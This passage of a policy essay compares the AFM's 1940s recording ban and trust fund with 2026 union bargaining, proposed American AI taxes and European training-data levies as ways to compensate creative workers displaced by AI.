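Some performers outside the United States have considered collectively refusing to provide the material for copies, which is closer to Petrillo's approach. In December 2025 Equity, the British actors' union, announced that more than 99 percent of the film and television members who had voted were prepared to refuse digital scanning on set. About three-quarters of those eligible took part. The vote only tested opinion, and Equity would have needed a formal ballot to call on members to refuse.

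Refusing to be scanned would give British actors less power than the recording ban gave American musicians, because a studio can now make a replica without a scan, using footage shot for the film itself. The American actors' 2026 contract extends the replica rules to copies made this way. British actors who refused scans but still appeared on camera would be giving studios much of what they needed, so they would also need a contract restricting how studios used the footage.

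Early in 2026, many German dubbing actors stopped accepting jobs from Netflix because a new contract clause let the company use their recordings to train AI. Netflix warned that it might release programs with German subtitles instead. Viewers who are used to dubbing find subtitles a poor substitute, as choirs were for dance bands in 1943, but subtitles are available immediately and need no actors.

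The new American rule on dubbing does little for these actors. When it takes effect, a studio will need a Hollywood star's permission to make her replica speak German. She has no particular reason to protect the work of the German actor who normally dubs her, and if she agrees, he may lose the job without having been asked.

### Musicians and the labels in 2026

The AFM opened its 2026 talks with the record labels Universal, Sony, Warner and Disney's Hollywood Records by holding a rally in Times Square on March 11. *Musicians Take On A.I* (Elsila, 2026) gives the rally's slogan as "If A.I. learns, we should earn!" The union wanted consent, credit and compensation whenever a label lets an AI company train on union members' recordings. It soon sued Universal and Warner's labels over licenses they had already sold.

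The labels had agreed to pay singers when they released a synthetic performance, while the AFM wanted payment when a recording was used to train a model. The AFM's approach would cover some income that the singers' terms miss. If Suno pays a label for a catalog, musicians could receive a share even though Suno's customers, not the label, make the new songs. But the AFM would collect nothing from an AI company that trained on recordings without a license, unless the labels sued and shared what they won.

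AI developers need millions of recordings, and Elsila argues that this gives musicians leverage, but the labels own the recordings. Old records lost value as the 1942 recording ban went on, but a guitarist's 1985 record may be as useful for training as ever, and he cannot withdraw it. A new ban would cut off new sessions, but the labels could still license their old catalogs. It could hurt the labels because they want new hits, but much popular music now needs few or no session players.

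The demand for consent could also be hard to apply. If 40 musicians played on an orchestral recording and each independently had a 95 percent chance of agreeing to let the label license it, all 40 would agree only about 13 percent of the time. A label would understandably resist giving every player a veto. A collective right like the one in the Commercials Contract would be more practical, because the label could negotiate with the union once, but musicians who objected to AI would have to accept whatever the union agreed to.

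On October 20 the union began a public campaign, "Human Made, Human Paid," two weeks before it was due to resume talks on November 3. Labor Heritage Foundation's *‘Human Made, Human Paid’* (2026) quotes the union's president, Tino Gagliardi, as saying that the labels "cannot pocket profits built on the backs of human artistry" while leaving musicians out. The campaign has a petition, which resembles the coupons that three million people mailed to the Music Defense League.

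The new campaign makes a narrower request than the League did. In 1929 the union told the public that recorded music was bad. The American Federation of Musicians' *Human Made Human Paid* (2026) states that the union is "not here to fight technology," and the composer Will Wells, a member who spoke for the campaign, said much the same. This position is easier to defend to people who enjoy AI tools. The union also does not have to persuade listeners that they dislike what they are hearing, as the League tried and failed to do.

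The petition has the League's main weakness, because people can sign it and keep streaming the labels' music. Houghton (2026), in *AFM launches 'Human Made, Human Paid' AI Music Campaign*, compares the petition to the publicity that writers and actors used against the studios. But those unions were also on strike in 2023, and the studios could not finish most scripted productions without them. The AFM had public sympathy and a plausible lawsuit, both useful in bargaining, but these cost the labels little from week to week.

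Houghton also suggests, without giving a calculation, that each major label could earn billions of dollars from AI licenses and lawsuits. The licenses are secret, so the union is bargaining for a share of an amount it does not know. By early December 2026, neither side had announced an agreement.

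## What the record implies for AI transition policy

Unlike session musicians, whose union can bargain with the record labels, most people whose work AI may replace have no union, and many sell to clients who have never signed a union contract. Help for them will probably have to come from AI transition policy, meaning public measures that slow, tax or cushion the replacement of workers by AI. By December 2026, members of Congress and several European governments had proposed such measures, most of which resemble something a union had already tried.

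### When owners had to pay

Unions usually won payment when the owner of a machine still needed the workers. Theaters with sound equipment could ignore the AFM, but record companies couldn't release new songs without musicians.

AI developers need a given creative work much less often than a record company needed a band. An illustrator can withhold her next drawing, but models have already learned from her old ones and can produce new drawings without her. She keeps a little bargaining power because developers want recent material. Film actors have more because studios still need them for most productions, though that could change before their contract expires in 2030.

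Competition among a few large buyers also helped. RCA Victor and Columbia gave in partly because Decca had settled and was taking their customers. A few developers make the leading AI models, so in principle one of them could settle first and put pressure on the rest, as Decca did. But developers buy licenses mostly from the owners of creative works, and so far the owners are the ones who have stopped acting together. Universal and Warner sued Suno and Udio, then settled separately. If a developer needs only two of three big catalogs to build a good model, each owner has a reason to sign before the others.

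France's royalty societies may try to avoid this. An official oversight commission has urged seven of them, including the music society Sacem, to agree on common principles for their first AI licenses, according to *Les géants de l'IA paieront-ils les auteurs pour leurs œuvres ?* (Loupia, 2026).

The cost also had to be small. Record companies could afford a royalty of about 1 percent of the retail price, while television producers went abroad to escape a levy of 5 percent of a show's budget. A levy of a few percent on AI services would be easy to afford by this standard.

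Finally, the law had to permit the arrangement. American courts treated the 1942 recording ban as a labor dispute, which exempted it from antitrust law. Self-employed illustrators who jointly refused to work below a certain price would have much less protection, because the exemption generally covers employees. Copyright may not help them either. CCIA, a trade association of technology companies, has asked a federal court in California to confirm that training AI on copyrighted works is fair use, which would let developers train on them without permission (CCIA 2026).

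Few occupations could organize a stoppage like the AFM's today, when about a tenth of American workers belong to a union, compared with roughly a third in the 1940s. But a government, unlike a union, can tax companies that never signed a contract. The television levy failed because producers owed it only if they used the union's musicians. A tax on every filmed show broadcast in the United States would also have covered shows whose music was recorded in Munich.

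### A levy with a fund for jobs

The closest American counterpart to the record royalty is the AI Tax and Work Protection Act, which Representative Greg Casar and two other House Democrats introduced in August 2026. Large AI companies would owe the higher of 3 percent of their AI revenue or 2 percent of the value of their tokens, the small units of data that a model processes (Osmonbekov, 2026, *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs*). The token tax would be higher only if the tokens were worth more than one and a half times the revenue, which might happen if a company gave AI away inside another product.

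The money would pay for a Work Protection Administration. According to Representative Casar's *Casar Leads Introduction of New Bill To Protect Workers* (2026), it would make grants to states, cities, unions and others to create jobs in fields such as housing and child care. The AFM's trust fund also paid for work that served the public. The new jobs would be steadier than the fund's occasional concerts, but an illustrator might have to become a builder or a carer to get one.

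Casar also expects the tax to save jobs by helping to offset automation's tax advantage. At the starting rates, it would offset very little. Suppose an employer pays an illustrator $60,000 a year and can replace her with AI services costing $10,000. If the AI company passes on the whole 3 percent tax, the employer pays $300 more for those services. Dismissing her saves the employer about $4,590 in payroll tax, or 7.65 percent of her wages.

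The table compares several charges, excluding payroll tax. Gabriel Weinberg, founder of the search company DuckDuckGo, has said his company would be willing to pay a 10 percent token tax. The $10,000 figure for the layoff tax is illustrative.

| Charge | Employer's extra cost in the first year | Saving from replacing the illustrator |
|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | $50,000 |
| 3 percent of AI revenue | $300 | $49,700 |
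| 10 percent on tokens | $1,000 | $49,000 |
| Layoff tax | $10,000 | $40,000 |
| Her full wage, as under the Tilly tax | $60,000 | A loss of $10,000 |

The fund would also need the 3 percent tax from 200 such replacements to pay for one job at the illustrator's old wage. The AFM's trust fund was far more generous, with a 1959 allocation of about 11 percent of a pit musician's pay for each theater job lost. Matching that would require a 66 percent tax on the AI services that replaced her. The comparison is somewhat unfair to Casar's bill, because the tax would also apply to the many uses of AI that replace nobody. If only a tenth of AI spending replaced workers, the fund would receive $3,000 for each illustrator dismissed, or 5 percent of her wage.

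Models with downloadable weights are harder to tax because a company can run one on its own computers without buying AI services. Under Casar's bill, the company would owe the tax if it used the model "to reduce workforce costs." But it could claim it used the model to get better drawings, just as an advertiser can claim an artistic reason for using a synthetic performer. The tax authority would have trouble disproving this, especially if the company had never employed an illustrator.

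Senator Mike Rounds, a Republican who co-chairs the Senate's AI caucus, opposes taxing AI for a different reason. "If you start to tax it, you slow it down, and it goes elsewhere," he said in Roll Call's *Artificial intelligence becomes ripe target for taxes* (2026). That is a good objection to a tax on data centers, such as Senator Elizabeth Warren's proposed tax on their energy use, because companies can build them in other countries. It is much weaker against a tax on AI sold to American customers, which could also apply to Chinese sellers.

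Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed that the government take a share of AI companies. Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026) describes a fund that would pay dividends to the public and spend money on housing and other needs. Companies with more than $200 million in annual sales would pay a one-time tax in stock, giving the government a 50 percent stake. No union in music won anything like this. The public would gain if AI companies became very profitable, but a displaced worker would receive no more than anyone else.

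### Notice, staffing and income

A duty to report layoffs is much cheaper than a tax. Representative Sara Jacobs, who also sponsored Casar's bill, has co-introduced a bill that would require large employers and federal agencies to report AI-related layoffs to the Labor Department. Two Republican and two Democratic senators have proposed the AI Workforce PREPARE Act, which would improve federal tracking of such layoffs and provide for a study of rapid retraining. Employers would pay for the reporting, and some would surely dislike the publicity.

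As Osmonbekov describes them, these bills would require less than the actors' contract does. The contract requires a studio to notify the union and bargain before it uses a synthetic performer, while the bills would only require an employer to report that it had dismissed people. These reports could help officials decide when to act, but they would not cover most creative work, because a client who stops hiring a freelance composer has not laid anyone off.

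None of the bills Osmonbekov covers would set a minimum number of human workers. Such minimums exist mainly in union contracts, including those for Broadway orchestras and television writers' rooms. The Lea Act suggests one reason for legislators to avoid them, since judges and economists could not agree on how many musicians a radio station needed. Officials would face the same question about how many illustrators an advertising agency needs.

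A layoff tax is the nearest public substitute. *34 Ways to Tax AI* (Ramzanali, 2026), a catalog from a Vanderbilt University policy group, lists this option along with a surcharge for displaced workers. Employers would pay both. But a new agency with no illustrators would owe nothing, which would give it an advantage over an older agency that had employed them for years. Some employers might also hesitate to hire people they could later have to pay to dismiss. A Broadway minimum avoids the first problem because it applies to new producers as well as old ones.

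Senator Mark Kelly's bill would raise unemployment benefits to at least 75 percent of wages for 26 weeks. An illustrator who had earned $60,000 a year would receive about $865 a week, or $22,500 in all. New York's printers got far more because their guarantees lasted until they retired. About a fifth of Washington's displaced theater musicians had no job a year later, months after Kelly's benefit would have run out. Unemployment insurance generally excludes the self-employed, so the bill would do nothing for many freelancers unless it widened eligibility.

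The Make AI Work for Americans Act, announced in Senator Mark Kelly's *Kelly Introduces Bill to Make Sure Big Tech Pays Fair Share* (2026), would tax digital advertising, AI use and the "excess profits" of AI firms, and put the money in a trust fund. Congress would start the fund with $30 billion, which the fund would later repay, according to Roll Call's *Tech taxes would drive Kelly’s labor-focused ‘AI Horizon Fund’* (2026).

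The choice of tax matters. Ramzanali notes that about three-quarters of federal revenue comes from taxes on labor, so automation would reduce the government's income just when more people needed benefits. The AFM's levy on theater wages had the same weakness. Revenue from a tax on AI use would grow as AI spread. A tax on excess profits might raise nothing for years because, according to Ramzanali, OpenAI and Anthropic do not make a profit.

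Two House members, Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler, would instead give employers a tax credit for 30 percent of what they spend on AI training, up to $2,500 per employee. An employer would have to spend about $8,300 on training an employee to claim the full amount. The credit would help employees whom a company wants to keep, like the projectionists' assistants in Washington's theaters. It would not help people who had already lost their jobs, and taxpayers rather than AI companies would pay part of the cost.

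Kelly's and Sanders's bills had no co-sponsors when Roll Call reported on them in September. Any of these bills that Congress has not passed by January 3, 2027, will expire, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them.

### Payment for training data in Europe

European governments have gone further on payment for creative works. In the autumn of 2026 the European Commission consulted the public on copyright and AI, with responses due by November 3 (The Brussels Times, *EU probes copyright dilemmas from AI to live-event piracy in new consultation*, 2026). Germany's response proposed that AI services pay when they generate material that competes with human work. Royalty societies would distribute the money, but only to copyright owners who let developers train on their works for free; other owners could refuse and negotiate their own licenses (Schwarzkopp, *Bundesregierung will Suno &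 Co für generierte Musik zur Kasse bitten*, 2026).

The German plan, like the record royalty, would charge for the machine's output, but it is hard to decide which output competes with human work. A song that Suno generates for a café probably replaces recorded music the café would have played, while a joke song about a friend's birthday probably replaces nothing, because nobody would have hired a composer for it.

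Open Future, a European policy group, would avoid this question by charging companies that sell access to a model. Its *Sharing the Value of AI training* (2026) proposes that they pay a percentage of their EU revenue from those sales into a single fund, wherever they trained the model. In return, they could train on anything publicly available, even if the owner objected. Owners who wanted to keep their works out would have to put them behind a paywall or another barrier. A company would owe nothing for releasing an open-source model but would have to pay if it sold access to it.

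Open Future does not specify what rate AI companies would pay. Suppose they earned €5 billion in the EU and paid 2 percent, or €100 million. If libraries, museums and public broadcasters received 30 percent of that, €70 million would remain for creators and other rights holders. Divided equally among 3 million of them, that would be about €23 each. In 1959, when a dollar bought much more, the AFM's trust fund allocated about $24 per union member.

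Much of the money meant for creators could also go to publishers and record labels. Rijo (2026), in *AI licensing fees may bypass creators, University of Amsterdam paper argues*, reports that license fees go to whoever holds the rights, who may not be the author. Open Future would guarantee authors and performers a share, a better deal than session musicians have had from Udio's licenses. But a young composer with few works online would still receive very little.

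Creative Commons' *Key Issues* (2026) supports a levy but opposes giving creators a right to payment. The organization, which publishes free licenses for sharing creative work, wants the money to support open information in general. This resembles the dispute between Petrillo and the recording musicians over who had earned the royalty.

Technology companies have objected mainly to controls on training. Wham (2026), in *Copyright & AI*, warned that compulsory systems that let owners opt out could work poorly while making AI development harder and more expensive. The German government acknowledged that new rules could raise the price of AI models or limit their availability.

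Some developers prefer a levy. The French company Mistral called for one in 2026, and Open Future consulted it while preparing the proposal. A modest levy might well be worth paying for the right to train without being sued, provided Mistral's competitors had to pay it too. Radio stations made a similar calculation in 1938, when they accepted the union's hiring quotas on condition that nearly all of their competitors did too. The owners of large catalogs have more reason to oppose a levy, since they could no longer refuse to let developers train on anything they had made publicly available.

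On December 3, thirteen EU countries asked the European Commission to consider a legal right to payment for creators whose works AI developers use, according to Teraz.sk's *Trinásť krajín EÚ navrhuje, aby firmy vyvíjajúce AI platili umelcov* (2026). Germany organized the appeal, Satellifacts' *UE / Droit d'auteur* (2026) reported. The Commission would have to propose such a law. It would then normally need the support of the European Parliament and of 15 of the 27 member governments, representing 65 percent of the EU's population.

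### What voters want

American polls show support for taxing AI, but they don't show whether voters would rather tax it, slow it or compensate the people it replaces. Ramzanali cites an October 2026 poll in which 64 percent of voters in battleground states supported new taxes on AI and big technology companies. In a June poll, 69 percent of working-class voters supported taxing "large corporations that replace workers with AI" to help workers. Ramzanali's paper gives no sample sizes, and advocacy groups published both polls.

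The two polls asked different groups different questions, so the five-point difference does not mean that voters care more about compensation. The June question also named an unpopular payer and a sympathetic recipient, which makes it easy to say yes. A better test would ask the same people to choose among, for example, a tax that raised the price of AI by 10 percent, a one-year delay in its use, and an equally costly payment to displaced workers.

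Support for slowing AI may be broad too. Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, titled a memo on the polls "Huge Majorities Want AI Stopped Immediately." Ramzanali describes the memo more mildly, as evidence of support for regulation, worry about jobs and opposition to new data centers. People who hold all three views may still want to use AI.

In Britain, 88 percent of people who answered a government consultation through its website wanted AI companies to license the works they use, and 3 percent preferred the government's plan to let owners opt out. *Dream Machine* (Woodbridge and O'Hare, 2026) puts the number of website responses at 10,112. These people chose to take part, and many presumably had copyrights to protect, so their answers, like the Music Defense League's coupons, are weak evidence of what the general public thinks.

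Support for a tax may also be shallow. In an August Gallup survey cited by Roll Call, 27 percent of respondents worried that technology could soon make their jobs obsolete, so most supporters of a tax probably don't expect to need the money. They may lose interest if the tax raises the price of something they use, while AI companies would pay attention to even small changes in the rate.

### Whether the 1940s funds are a good model

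The best argument for copying the record royalty is that it funded some paid work for musicians without holding back recorded music. American record sales roughly doubled between 1948 and 1957, while companies were paying the royalty. A 3 percent tax on a $20 monthly AI subscription would likewise deter almost no one, since it would cost a customer at most 60 cents a month.

A small levy would hardly stop an employer from replacing anyone. To keep an illustrator in her job, the levy would have to take nearly all of what her employer would save by replacing her, and a levy that large would also keep customers from getting cheaper illustrations. Supporters of a small levy therefore need to defend it as a way to pay for help for workers who lose their jobs.

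The AFM was admittedly unusually powerful. Singers and actors have since won similar charges on synthetic performances, but only from employers who still needed human performers. A legislature could impose a levy even if the union lacked that kind of power, but it would need a majority willing to vote against the industry. For decades, American radio stations have kept Congress from making them pay performers.

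The small size of the old payments is a more serious problem. A government could set a higher rate, and a tax on sales would be harder to escape than the television levy was. But a higher rate would give companies a stronger reason to avoid the tax by running downloaded models themselves, so the tax might need intrusive enforcement just as it began to raise substantial revenue.

Another objection is that these arrangements protect insiders. New York's printers did this openly, and a right to payment for training data would favor people with large existing catalogs. The objection applies less well to the AFM's trust fund, which took money from the best-placed musicians and spread it so widely that those musicians rebelled. Public jobs that anyone could apply for, as in Casar's bill, would favor insiders even less.

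Alex Muresianu of the Tax Foundation, a center-right research group, thinks Congress should stick to tax reforms that make sense however AI develops. He told Roll Call that the worst predictions about jobs "haven't really materialized." That is a good reason to avoid a large tax now, but a weaker reason to avoid a small one, or one that rises only if the predictions come true.

Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, has argued for taxing AI by warning billionaires that if they do not support a good version of the tax, they will get "a bad version designed by a mob." The record companies' experience only partly supports him. They eventually had to accept the royalty, but Congress later turned against the union rather than the companies. AI companies may reasonably expect to do as well by waiting. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic answered when Osmonbekov asked whether they supported the taxes or public-ownership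 plans in Congress.

### How quickly help would have to come

Theater musicians waited about two decades for money from the royalty. Sound film reached New York in 1926, Decca agreed to pay the royalty in 1943, and the first money for concerts went out in 1947. A violinist who lost her job in 1930 at age 40 would have been 57 by then.

Creative workers have taken up AI at least as fast as theaters took up sound. About 60 percent of American theaters had sound equipment at the start of 1931, four and a half years after the Vitaphone's debut. Woodbridge and O'Hare cite a survey of 16,000 creators in eight countries by Adobe, which sells generative AI tools. It was published in late 2025, about three years after AI image generators became widely available, and 86 percent of respondents used generative AI. Many of them were probably using it to do their own work faster, so the figure is weak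 evidence of how many had lost work.

Jobs may disappear more slowly than the tools spread, as they did in theaters where contracts kept musicians on the payroll. Sam Altman of OpenAI said in May 2026 that the "jobs apocalypse" he had feared looked less likely, according to Roll Call. But a 17-year wait for compensation would be far too long even if AI displaced people no faster than sound film did.

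Bargaining has sometimes been much quicker. Advertisers agreed in the spring of 2025 to pay for synthetic performers, months before Tilly Norwood appeared at the Zurich Film Festival. Duncan Crabtree-Ireland of SAG-AFTRA has called collective bargaining "the fastest and most effective way" to regulate AI, Swezey reported. He has a good case where employers need union members, but an illustrator without a union has nobody negotiating a contract for her.

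Legislators can also act early, before companies have much income to defend. Performers won royalties from digital radio in 1995, when it was a very small business, but not from the already powerful AM and FM stations. This is a reason to pass a small AI levy soon and raise it later if necessary.

Casar's bill would raise the tax rate automatically when unemployment rose above 5 percent, so Congress would not have to vote again during a crisis. But the national unemployment rate is a poor measure of job losses in one occupation. The 17,900 theater jobs that musicians lost between 1926 and 1934 would have added less than a twentieth of a percentage point to it, while the Depression would have raised the tax even if machines had replaced no one.

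A rate tied to employment in each occupation would respond better, but someone would have to count freelancers. The AFM could count its theater players through its levy on their wages. No one has comparable figures for illustrators or session musicians, and the layoff reports that Congress is considering would not provide them.
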